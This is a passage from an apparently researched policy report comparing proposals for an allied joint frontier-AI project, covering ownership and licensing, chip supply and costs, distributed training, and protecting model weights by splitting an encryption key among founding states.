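| China outside the project, in good standing | 0.9% | Nothing | $890 million |

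The draft treaty leaves open how the eight founders would divide their 15%, which matters a great deal to the smallest, New Zealand. If the founders took equal shares, New Zealand would receive about 65 times as much as it would outside the project, but it would first have to pay $21 billion, about 8% of its annual GDP. If shares were based on the size of each founder's economy, it would pay and receive about a tenth as much. Either way, it would need eleven years of profits to recover its money. That is a decent return if the profits come, but other investments offer similar returns without a treaty. A founder's main advantage would be its powers over the project, such as the ability to shut down the data centres.

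The free shares would matter most to very small or poor countries. Tuvalu, whose economy produces roughly $60 million a year, would get $26 million. China would get about 0.005% of its annual output, which would hardly persuade it to give up independent frontier training. Even if profits were ten times higher, China would probably care more about the treaty's promises on trade and sovereignty.

### Tiers of partnership

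Under Belfield's partnership, allies would pay for access to the models and a chance for their companies to win work, but they would not necessarily own anything. He cites the F-35 programme as an example of such an arrangement.

Britain was the only partner in the top tier of the F-35 fighter programme and paid about $2 billion towards development. Italy and the Netherlands paid roughly $1 billion and $800 million for places in the second tier. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey each paid less than $200 million for places in the third. A higher tier gave a country more technology and more influence on the design. No country had a guaranteed quota of subcontracts, but Britain's BAE Systems won a large part of the work, including the rear fuselage of every aircraft.

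Even top-tier partners did not get the most sensitive technology. In 2009 the United States decided to withhold the fighter's software source code from all its partners, although Britain had asked for it for years. In an AI partnership on the same terms, an ally could pay billions of dollars and still not receive the model weights.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield considers two ways to share a finished model. The partnership could run it centrally and let users in member countries send it questions. Or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access at home. He compares this transfer to an enrichment plant shipping uranium fuel to power stations under inspection. The second option would let an ally's companies sell access to the model instead of buying it from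 the partnership.

Much of the profit would go to the American companies that do the work. Belfield considers this necessary to win their cooperation and to protect the stock market. Technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and part of their value rests on expected profits from AI. He leaves open who would own the models. Under American defence contracts, a contractor usually keeps ownership of the technology it develops, and the government gets rights to use it. If the partnership followed that practice, even the US government might not own the models.

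Belfield is also less definite than MacAskill about sharing the benefits with the rest of the world. He notes a moral case for it, since everyone bears some of the risk, but observes that many international agreements work more like deals. For example, poorer countries gave access to their genetic resources in return for a share of the gains. He leaves the question of what they could offer an AI project to further research.

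### A company owned by states

Leicht wants the governments that take the early risk to own the resulting laboratory. They would put up most of the $500 billion and later sell some of their shares to European investors, but keep as much as they thought strategically necessary. If they sold half, the laboratory would have to be worth $1 trillion for them to recover their money from the sale. Leicht calls the public stake a "volatile, overconcentrated sovereign wealth fund". A government that pulled out early would lose what it had put in.

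Older industrial companies could also contribute money, perhaps in return for exclusive access or a model adapted to their needs. Such deals could cause disputes among the owners. If a German carmaker bought exclusive use of a model, French and Italian taxpayers would have helped fund a competitor's advantage over their own carmakers.

State ownership would also make staff more expensive. American laboratories pay their researchers partly in shares that may become very valuable. Leicht's laboratory could not expect to list on the stock market for years, so it would have to pay in cash. This is partly why he expects personnel to cost $65 billion, including at least $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they would forfeit by leaving their employers.

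#### How the owners of Airbus changed

Leicht calls his plan an "Airbus model", but he wants the states to own the laboratory more fully than they ever owned Airbus. Airbus began in 1970 as an equal partnership between a state-owned French manufacturer and a group of mostly private German ones. Spain's state-owned CASA joined in 1971 with a stake of about 4%, and British Aerospace joined in 1979 with 20%. The partners kept their own factories, and Airbus sold the aircraft they built together.

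Governments gave much of their support as loans for developing new aircraft, and the manufacturers repaid the loans from sales. Similar loans for training runs would let states recover their money without running a company. But lending doesn't automatically give a state the right to use the model, so the loan agreement would have to grant it.

In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into EADS, a publicly listed company, which bought the British share of Airbus in 2006. The French state owned 15% of EADS at first, and the carmaker DaimlerChrysler held the German stake. When DaimlerChrysler wanted to sell, the German government bought shares to keep its influence equal to France's. France and Germany now own about 11% of Airbus each and Spain about 4%. Private investors own nearly all the rest.

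Airbus took thirty years to move from a partnership of manufacturers to a single listed company. Leicht would start with the single company, which would spare the project a long struggle over whose factory does what. But the Airbus partners had national champions to protect throughout that time, and the members of an AI project would too.

Tan and colleagues would keep those champions as owners, each with its own adapted version of the shared model. States could buy shares in the venture. The brief leaves open whether it would be a merger like Airbus, a cooperative like the early Visa (which its member banks owned), or a looser federation.

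The brief also warns that a foreign company may buy a developer that taxpayers have supported. AMD, now a partner in Europe's EFAI laboratory, bought Finland's Silo AI for $665 million in 2024, after Silo had used Finnish and EU supercomputers. Members could prevent this by keeping a majority of the shares or a "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over a sale.

### Licences in proportion to contributions

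Members could also share a model by contract, no matter who owned it. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that all members could share the licensing rights, or each could get rights in proportion to its contribution.

Proportional licences are harder to design than proportional dividends. A member that pays 2% of the cost has no use for 2% of a model. The project could instead vary how much computing time each member gets, how early it gets a new model, or whether it may modify the model and sell it abroad. Less computing time would somewhat inconvenience a small member, while a year's delay could leave it with a model that its competitors have already replaced. Equal licences avoid this problem but encourage members to pay as little as they can.

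Licences also affect whether the project makes any money. If companies in ten countries can all sell the same model to the same customers, competition will push the price down towards the cost of running it. Users would benefit, but the project would have less income for its next training run. It could charge the companies a fee for each use or give each one a home market, as Tan and colleagues' comparison with national airlines suggests. But EU competition law limits agreements that divide up the market.

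### Secrets matter more than patents

In most joint research programmes, partners negotiate carefully over patents. According to Abecassis and colleagues, however, frontier AI depends mainly on trade secrets, because the leading laboratories avoid revealing crucial technical information.

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for about 20 years, but only in the countries that grant it and only if the inventor publishes how the invention works. Patents suit AI developers poorly because competitors could read the patent, the developer could rarely prove that someone had used its method inside a closed data centre, and the method would be obsolete before the patent expired.

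A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A frontier laboratory's trade secrets might include its model weights, its mix of training data, the settings of a training run or a list of failed experiments. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise to keep it confidential, but not someone who makes the same discovery independently. Legal protection ends once the secret becomes public.

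Secret methods are difficult to own jointly. Five states can each take a fifth of the royalties from a patent without knowing anything about the technology. But a state can use a secret method only if its researchers learn it, and every additional person who knows it may leak it. A member that agrees not to learn the method can still collect profits, but it could not continue the work alone.

The members would also bring their own secrets. Suppose Mistral contributed a training method and the project's researchers improved it. Mistral would want to go on using the original and keep it from competitors such as Cohere, while the other members would expect rights to the improvement. Abecassis and colleagues want any agreement to protect existing property and provide for sharing what the partners develop together, including secrets. Existing and jointly developed work would soon be hard to separate,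 so the partners would need to record at the start what each of them had brought.

MacAskill's organisation would have a similar problem with its contractor. The organisation would own the models, but the contractor's engineers would know how to make them. If the organisation gave the next contract to another company, it could hand over the files and written instructions, but not the engineers' experience. The contractor would therefore have a strong position when its contract came up for renewal.

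Staff who change jobs also take secrets with them. Leicht hopes to recruit engineers from American laboratories, which could later hire them back. MAGIC's ban on similar work by former staff would protect its secrets better, but many good researchers would refuse to join on those terms.

### Buying shares in private companies instead

Allies could own part of frontier AI without a joint project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more private companies develop AGI under government regulation, and that people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. He regards the present situation as a rough version of this model, which governments could improve by opening the companies to more foreign investors and promising not to seize them.

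His main argument is practical. Courts and investors have long experience with shares and property rights, whereas a treaty organisation for AGI would be untested. AI companies would resist the model less than a government takeover, and private investors could supply the money. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary of the debate, estimates that the model would take months to set up, while an international organisation would take years. Wide ownership might also protect the companies. A government that wanted to seize one would face opposition from powerful shareholders at home and abroad, and rival states with a stake in its success would have less reason to sabotage it.

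Bostrom also defends the model as fairer than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. He puts worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, and a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else at 0.96. But this advantage largely disappears if the alternative is a joint project. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9% of the world's population, so by the same method a project owned equally by their citizens would score 0.91. The free tenth for other countries would lower the figure further.

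The main objection is that shares bring income but little control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while special shares, which might go to the founders and other key parties, carry a thousand each. If 1% of the shares were special and the rest were ordinary, holders of the special shares would have 91% of the votes, so foreign investors could own most of the company and still be outvoted on every decision.

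Even a majority of votes would not protect a foreign shareholder from the host government. If a Canadian pension fund had owned a tenth of Anthropic in June 2026, the fund's staff would still have lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Bostrom accepts that the US government might restrict foreign sales of the best AI. He suggests that it could promise, by law or treaty, not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares, and that the company could place some data centres in other countries. The promise would protect the investment, but the government could keep its promise and still stop exports. Data centres abroad would help more if they held a copy of the model that the US government could not switch off.

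Some critics doubt that the United States can make a credible promise even about property. According to Algon, Bostrom replies that investors still buy large quantities of American government bonds, so they evidently expect the country to honour its financial commitments. This is reasonable evidence about financial promises, but it has little bearing on access to a model, which the government can withdraw without any financial default.

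The host state would also tax the profits before foreign shareholders got anything. At the US federal rate of 21%, a profit of $100 billion would leave $79 billion for shareholders. A 1.9% stake would then earn about $1.5 billion, compared with $1.9 billion from an untaxed treaty organisation. Bostrom acknowledges that other countries might prefer the treaty organisation for this reason.

The price of the shares could matter more than the tax. The founders of a joint project pay what it costs to build a model, while someone who buys shares in a successful company pays for the profits the market already expects, and the difference goes to the existing owners. Wei Dai, a critic whom Algon cites, objects that Bostrom's model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the danger from AI. Bostrom answers that it might be wrong to punish people financially after the fact for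 following the incentives they had. He would accept higher taxes on their gains, but not rates close to 100%.

A government could buy shares in American AI companies while it negotiated a joint project. If those companies came to dominate the world economy, the dividends would help replace lost tax revenue at home. The government would still need a separate agreement to keep its hospitals and armed forces supplied with their models.

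## Who would supply the chips and the money, and would they suffice?

Shares in a joint laboratory are worth little unless the laboratory can train a competitive model. Training one takes chips, electricity, staff and money. The allies outside the United States could probably raise the money, but American companies design nearly all of the best chips and own most of those already in use.

### Where the chips are

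According to Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had AI chips equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. These figures count only known clusters. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *GPU Clusters* that the underlying dataset covered 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. They believe the sample is broadly representative, so the proportions are more reliable than the totals. OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than Abecassis and colleagues counted for the whole United States.

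The world's stock of AI chips had grown to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future, puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, or about a million H100 equivalents. China's share is also about 5% when measured in H100 equivalents, but 11.5% when measured by electrical power, because its chips use more electricity for the same work.

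Europe's share may be falling. The same forecast puts European capacity at around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Global capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and is growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, so Europe would end the year with about 3% of the total. The forecasters say their list of European data centres may be incomplete.

Governments own few of these chips. Pilz and colleagues found that private companies' share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A state that promised chips to a joint project would have to buy or rent most of them.

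### Where the data centres would stand

The draft treaty published by Forethought would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in the other founding countries. MacAskill wants a large American share partly to win Washington's support. He also notes that electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in other likely founding countries, and that generating capacity would be easier to add there. The other founders would host half of the chips while paying only 15% of the cost, so they would have more physical control than their share of the funding alone would give them.

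In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield would put all the clusters in the United States. He thinks a network of data centres in several countries would cost more, be harder to protect from spies and make it harder to show that nobody was secretly training a model. A site near an international city could still attract foreign scientists, as Geneva does for CERN.

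Abecassis and colleagues propose pooling European and other allied sites. They count on public supercomputers such as Germany's JUPITER, which has 24,000 AI chips, and on five gigafactories they expected by 2027. That date now looks unrealistic, because the European Commission only opened bidding for seven sites in July 2026.

Leicht would put data centres both in countries that can build quickly and in countries that can build on a large scale. He suggests Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal for renewable power, France and Finland for nuclear power, and former industrial zones in Germany that already have strong grid connections. Some countries would get a data centre for political reasons. He argues that Europe can build fast in an emergency, citing the liquefied gas terminals that Germany built within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

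A lack of electricity would probably not stop such a project. Europe 2031 forecasts that existing and announced data centres will give Europe almost 21 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2031, and Leicht's project would need five or six. But those data centres belong to companies with their own plans, and the project would have to outbid them for chips.

### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht's budget is the only detailed one for a frontier project without the United States. He warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off, though he is fairly confident they are the right order of magnitude.

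| Item | Cost over four years | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with 5–6 gigawatts of power |
| Political compensation | $80 billion | Cheaper electricity for households and industry, payments to host regions and to people who lose out |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,000 people, including the shares they forfeit by leaving their employers |
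| Company buyouts | $25 billion | Roughly half of the members' existing AI sector |
| Interim computing | $25 billion | Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new sites open |
| Energy | $13 billion | $10 billion for grids and power stations, $3 billion for running costs |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | Access for the first 18 months |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** | |

A Blackwell chip has about 2.4 times the computing power of an H100, so 3 million of them equal about 7 million H100s. That is a third of the world's stock in May 2026 and seven times Europe's.

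Among the smaller items, Leicht's budget seems to allow too much for senior researchers and too little for electricity. He sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the $5 million to $8 million a year he would pay them, four years would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. He allows $3 billion for electricity, which would last little more than a year at full size if the finished data centres used 70% of a 5.5-gigawatt capacity and paid $80 per megawatt-hour, or about $2.7 billion a year. Neither correction changes the total much, because chips and data centres make up well over half of it.

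The $80 billion for political compensation is harder to check. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes" and expects the public to turn against the project as AI becomes less popular. He argues that governments are already considering some of these payments for other reasons. Without the compensation, the project would cost about $420 billion, but a change of government in one large member state could then end the project.

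The coalition could afford the full sum. The EU, Canada and Australia have a combined GDP of roughly $25 trillion, so $125 billion a year would be about 0.5% of it. Leicht compares the burden with Germany's special debt packages and with what governments spent to protect their economies during the pandemic. Belfield points out that governments borrowing together spread the risk and may therefore pay less interest than one government making "one truly huge bet". The obstacle is political, because ministers would have to commit the money before seeing a competitive model.

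Member governments might also have to keep paying after the first model. Leicht thinks the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after it starts, but that the model would stay at the frontier for only about three months. American developers pay for the next model partly from their sales. The joint laboratory would start with few customers besides its own governments, and Leicht suggests that members may have to push their companies to use its models. Those companies would become less competitive if the models were worse than the American ones.

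### Checking the forecasts against 2026

Estimates of what frontier AI will cost differ enormously, partly because some authors price a training run and others the cluster it runs on.

| Author | One training run | One cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | $6.6 billion in 2028 | $20.6 billion in 2028 |
| Belfield | $1–10 billion by 2028, $10–100 billion by 2030 | $10–100 billion by 2028, $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030 |
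| Aschenbrenner | No figure | Hundreds of billions by 2028, over $1 trillion by 2030 |
| MacAskill | $1 trillion by 2030 | No figure |

Developers use a cluster for many training runs, so only part of the cluster's price should count toward each run. Belfield finds that a cluster typically costs about ten times as much as a run. At that ratio, MacAskill's $1 trillion run would need a $10 trillion cluster. Epoch AI reports that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so MacAskill's figure makes more sense as the price of a cluster.

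Abecassis and colleagues extended past trends to estimate costs. For the training run, they started from the $480 million that xAI's Grok 4 cost in 2025 and multiplied by 2.4 each year. For the cluster, they started from the $3 billion that xAI paid for the hardware behind Grok 3 and multiplied by 1.9. The two estimates overlap because the cost of a run already includes part of the chips' price. They also cover only one run and one cluster, while a leading company may pay for several in a year.

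Their estimate of the cost of a training run, which implies about $1.15 billion for 2026, has held up fairly well. The largest models of that year probably took around 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train. An H100 performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that developers can use for training, and a long run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the run would take about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $0.7 billion to $1 billion at $2 to $3 an hour.

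Abecassis and colleagues' cluster estimate was much too low. It implies $5.7 billion for the leading cluster of 2026. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. It would have cost $5.7 billion only if SpaceXAI had paid less than $4,000 per H100 equivalent. Leicht's budget works out at about $40,000 per H100 equivalent, including the buildings and a premium for inexperience. Even at $14,000, Colossus 2 would have cost as much as Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading cluster of 2028. Their trend failed because the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

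Leicht's total is closer to what companies spend. In his plan, chips, data centres and interim rentals come to about $80 billion a year. From July to September 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion. That is nearly $40 billion at an annual rate, or about half the project's spending. If Anthropic's spending grew by 50% a year, its four-year total would match the project's. Anthropic spends part of its money on serving customers. The project would have to do little of that at first, so it could use a larger share of its chips for research.

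Leicht's project compares less well with OpenAI, whose stock of compute grew seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year. Another year at that pace would give OpenAI about 7 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. The project would then finish its four-year build with as much compute as OpenAI had near the start of that period. Leicht describes 3 million chips as a minimum and assumes that American laboratories will add more than they have announced.

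### What Europe's current plans would provide

EFAI, the European laboratory launched in December 2026, is far smaller. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives its allocation as 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to running about 11,400 chips continuously, less than half the number in JUPITER. Leicht's 3 million chips would supply the same number of GPU-hours in about a day and a half.

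If EFAI's chips were about as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of their top 8-bit speed, the whole year's allocation would supply 2.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Because a laboratory also needs computing time for experiments, it might spend only a third of the allocation on its largest training run. That run would use about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough to train GPT-4 five times but only a fifth of what Grok 4 took in 2025.

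If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's size, they will reach about 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in the summer of 2027, soon after EFAI is due to open. That is more than a hundred times the size of EFAI's run, so the laboratory would start about three years behind in compute.

This matters less for EFAI's stated purpose, which is to study new kinds of AI such as models of the physical world. Researchers can test many ideas with 11,400 chips. But if an idea worked, they would need a much larger machine to show that it could compete with frontier models.

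The table compares these stocks of compute. It assumes that EFAI and JUPITER use chips equivalent to H100s, and that the gigafactories and Leicht's project use Blackwell chips.

| Stock of compute | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| EFAI's yearly allocation, used evenly | 11,400 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 |
| Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China | 81,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million |
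| Seven EU gigafactories, if built | 1.7 million |
| Leicht's project after four years | 7 million |
| World, May 2026 | 20 million |

The EU's seven planned gigafactories together would have only slightly more computing power than Colossus 2 already has. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion was committed when the bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). Even the full €30 billion would come to about €43,000 for each of the 700,000 chips the EU wants, roughly half the price Leicht assumes. If his price is right, the EU could buy only about half of them.

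The economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others want to go much further. They have proposed that Europe should have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*. Europe 2031's forecast implies a world total of about 300 gigawatts in 2030, so Europe would need about 45 gigawatts, which would cost more than $2 trillion at Leicht's prices. Private investors would have to pay for most of it, and many of the chips would serve American companies' customers. A high European share would give governments some leverage over those companies, but a joint laboratory would still need its own chips.

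Time is also short. In November 2026 an EU envoy said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). Epoch AI finds that developers can build the largest data centres on empty land and have them running in under two years. Even a project that matched this pace might therefore miss the envoy's deadline.

### Could the United States refuse to sell the chips?

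All of these projects would depend on American suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that computing power in practice means American chips, and that their plan assumes members can keep buying them. To reduce this dependence, members would also have to invest in making their own chips.

Leicht thinks Washington could easily block chip sales to the project. It already has the legal powers, and most supplies pass through one American company, Nvidia, which could sell the same chips to customers at home. If Washington had just denied its allies the best models, it would have an obvious reason to stop them from buying the chips to build their own. The project might even find it harder to get chips than China does, because American officials worry that cutting China off would speed up the growth of China's chip industry, and they have less reason to worry about this with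 the allies.

Still, Nvidia would object to losing a customer that wanted 3 million chips, and Leicht notes that Nvidia has far more influence on the administration than Anthropic does. American officials might also think the project hopeless and let it buy as many chips as it wants. Neither of these would keep protecting the project if it began to succeed.

Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would restrict the machines, raw materials and components that American AI depends on if the United States stopped selling chips to the project. The most important are ASML's chip-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. If South Korea joined, members could also restrict memory chips. He thinks this threat is more credible than earlier talk of using ASML's monopoly because a whole coalition would stand behind it and would demand only that the United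 States keep selling chips. The threat would also give Nvidia a reason to lobby for the project, since its chips cannot be made without these supplies.

Europe 2031 supports part of this argument. It forecasts that growth in AI compute will slow from a factor of 2.2 a year now to 1.25 a year by 2031, mainly because of lithography. If new EUV machines are already the tightest constraint, withholding them would hurt.

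Halting sales of new ASML machines, however, would hurt the United States slowly, because existing machines would keep printing chips for as long as someone maintained them. It would also hurt the project, since most of ASML's machines go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and the Taiwanese factories make the Nvidia chips that the project wants to buy. ASML could get faster results by withdrawing its engineers and spare parts, but the United States could respond by withholding components, such as the light sources that ASML's own subsidiary builds in San Diego. An American ban on chip sales would take effect with the next delivery, while the allies' response might take a year or more to reduce American supplies noticeably.

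The Netherlands would also suffer most, because it would lose ASML's sales and face most of the retaliation. The threat would be believable only if other members promised in advance to compensate the Dutch. Leicht himself calls the shield "a highly risky bet", because the coalition could no longer use the same leverage to bargain for access to American models.

China offers a rough idea of what the allies could do without American chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, twice Leicht's figure, and the data centre uses about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 needs for the same performance. China spent years building up its chip industry to get this far. The allies have ASML, which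 China lacks, but no chip designer comparable to Huawei, let alone Nvidia.

### Training one model at several sites

Members of a pooled project could avoid quarrelling over who hosts one giant data centre if each hosted some of the chips. Whether the sites could then train a single model together depends on how often they must exchange results.

During training, groups of chips process different batches of data, calculate adjustments to the model's weights, and combine those adjustments before starting the next step. Combining them is almost instantaneous over the very fast cables inside one data centre, but takes longer between countries. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, produces two terabytes of adjustments, which take 160 seconds to cross a link of 100 gigabits a second. If the calculations for each step take 20 seconds, the chips would be idle most of the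 time.

Developers can reduce the wait by buying faster links, compressing the adjustments or exchanging them less often. If each site trained on its own for 100 steps before exchanging results, the wait would add only 8% to the training time. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse.

Belfield cites a 2022 experiment in which spreading the training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model across sites made it take 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. If the same slowdown applied to the seven gigafactories, their 700,000 chips would do the work of 300,000 to 410,000 chips in one place. But the experiment gives little idea of the slowdown now, because it is old and today's largest open models are about two thousand times as large. Abecassis and colleagues, however, expect a single large site to have only a marginal advantage. They point to work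 by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol, in which each computing centre contributes to shared training but keeps control of its own data.

The AI Alliance, a non-profit that IBM and Meta founded, is planning Project Tapestry, a larger test of whether institutions in several countries can develop a frontier-scale model together. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* lists participants from Switzerland, India, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. So far they have held a planning workshop and published a report.

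The members could put pre-training in one large data centre and divide the rest of the work among other sites. Much of a frontier laboratory's compute goes on experiments, on running AI agents for its own researchers and on the later stages of training, and separate sites can do many of these jobs independently. The members would still have to agree on which state hosts the large data centre, and that choice would affect more than efficiency if the host might one day seize the model.

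### Faster research at the leading laboratories

A project that takes two years to reach the frontier has to aim at where the frontier will be by then, and the frontier is moving faster, according to METR, an independent evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

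Suppose the project starts a year behind the leader, measured at the earlier pace of progress, and tries to catch up in two years. If the leader kept to that pace, the project would have to improve one and a half times as fast. If the leader now moves at twice that pace, the project would need two and a half times the earlier pace. If it managed only the earlier pace against this faster leader, it would finish three years behind by the same measure.

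Followers do have an advantage, because they can learn from what the leaders have shown to be possible. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones despite the leaders' greater resources. The project could also use commercial AI agents to speed up its own research, if the leading companies sold them to it. METR's estimate covers one company and tasks with clear goals, so progress on less well-defined work may not have sped up as much.

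But the leading companies control much of what a follower would need. Anthropic limits the use of its best models for building rivals. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. Leicht hopes that OpenAI might sell agents to the project, or that American companies might accept an attractive offer before Washington noticed that the project could succeed. His $3 billion figure depends on at least one of these companies agreeing.

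The shortage of chips makes this problem worse. AI agents and the experiments they propose both need chips, so a laboratory with more compute can make better use of the same agents. A project like MacAskill's or Belfield's would largely avoid the problem because it would hire the leading American companies, along with the models they use internally.

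## Who would hold the model weights, and could one member seize them?

A joint project could spend billions of dollars training a model whose weights would be stored in a file. If the file were as large as Kimi K3's, someone with a 100-gigabit connection could copy it in under four minutes. A member that controlled the only copy could cut the others off, or secretly copy the model and retrain it to serve its own government. RAND, an American research institute, warned in a 2024 report that an attacker who obtains a model's weights gains "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

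### Four ways to keep the weights

The simplest arrangement is central custody, the first option in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The weights would stay in American data centres, and US security agencies would protect the buildings, networks and staff. Thieves would have few places to attack. But the allies would have no more physical control than Anthropic's foreign customers had in June. If the United States cut off access, a treaty would give them a stronger legal claim than a customer has, but they would have no model to use while they pursued it.

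Belfield's second option is to send copies of the weights to licensed bodies in each member state, much as an enrichment plant sends out uranium fuel. Inspectors would check that nobody passed the weights on or retrained the model to give it dangerous abilities.

Model weights are harder to police than uranium. An inspector can measure reactor fuel and notice that some is missing, but if a licensed body secretly copied the weights, nothing would be missing. Reactor fuel also needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas weights are ready to use. A government could seize the copy on its own territory, but the other members would keep theirs. Licensed copies therefore protect members well against a cut-off, at least until the model goes out of date.

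MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders a part. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. He proposes this only "if technically feasible", which it is for stored weights.

The project could also publish the weights, so that no member could deny them to another. But this only suits models that the members would be willing to let their enemies use.

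### How to split a key

The project could encrypt the weights with a key, a secret number of up to 78 digits. The encrypted file would be useless without the key, so the founders could control it by dividing up the key.

Cutting the key into nine pieces would be a bad way to share it. All nine founders would have to agree each time the key was used, and one lost piece could lock everybody out. It would also be insecure, because eight founders acting together would be missing only about nine digits, which a computer could guess quickly.

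The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, called threshold secret sharing, in 1979. In the following example, any two of the three members can recover the key, which is 5.

1. A computer picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a straight line that starts at the key: *y* = 5 + 3*x*.
2. It gives each member one point on the line. Member A gets *x* = 1, *y* = 8. Member B gets *x* = 2, *y* = 11. Member C gets *x* = 3, *y* = 14.
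3. It erases the key and the slope.
4. To unlock the file, two members combine their points. Between A's point and C's, *y* rises by 6 while *x* rises by 2, so the slope is 3. One step back from A's point, at *x* = 0, *y* is 8 − 3 = 5, which is the key.

A member acting alone has one point, and a line through one point can have any slope. Each slope gives a different key, so the member cannot tell which is right. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. With that change, a single point gives no information about the key, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

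Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a curve of the form

*y* = *k* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sup>3</sup> + *a*<sub>4</sub>*x*<sup>4</sup> + *a*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sup>5</sup>,

where *k* is the key and the other five coefficients are random. For MacAskill's nine founders, the computer would hand out nine points on such a curve. Any six founders could work out *k*, while five would know nothing about it.

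If one computer created the key, a member that controlled that computer could keep a copy. Cryptographic methods would let the founders create the shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists on one machine. Each founder would also need its own copy of the encrypted file, because six shares would be useless if the only file were in an American building that the other founders could not enter.

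### What six of nine would mean

Under this rule, the United States could not unlock a stored model without five other founders. Any six of the other founders could unlock it without the United States, which is absent from 28 of the 84 possible groups of six. Any four founders could prevent decryption by withholding their shares.

MacAskill gives each founder an equal share of the key that decrypts the weights but distributes votes by equity. With 52% of the votes, the United States could vote down a release, but six of the other eight founders could still decrypt the weights together. If those eight divided their equity equally, the six would have about 11% of the votes.

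The mismatch could also let a minority block a decision. Even if the United States won an ordinary vote to reload a model after maintenance, four founders with a few percent of the equity could stop the reload by withholding their key shares. Unless the treaty obliged founders to carry out valid decisions, they could use their key shares to reopen any vote they had lost.

One of the plan's main attractions for the allies is that they could unlock the model without the United States. MacAskill wants to guard against an American takeover, and if the US government closed the data centres on its territory, six other founders could restart the model in data centres on their own. But an American negotiator would see a group of foreign governments that could lawfully hold the means to take a strategic asset and use it as they liked.

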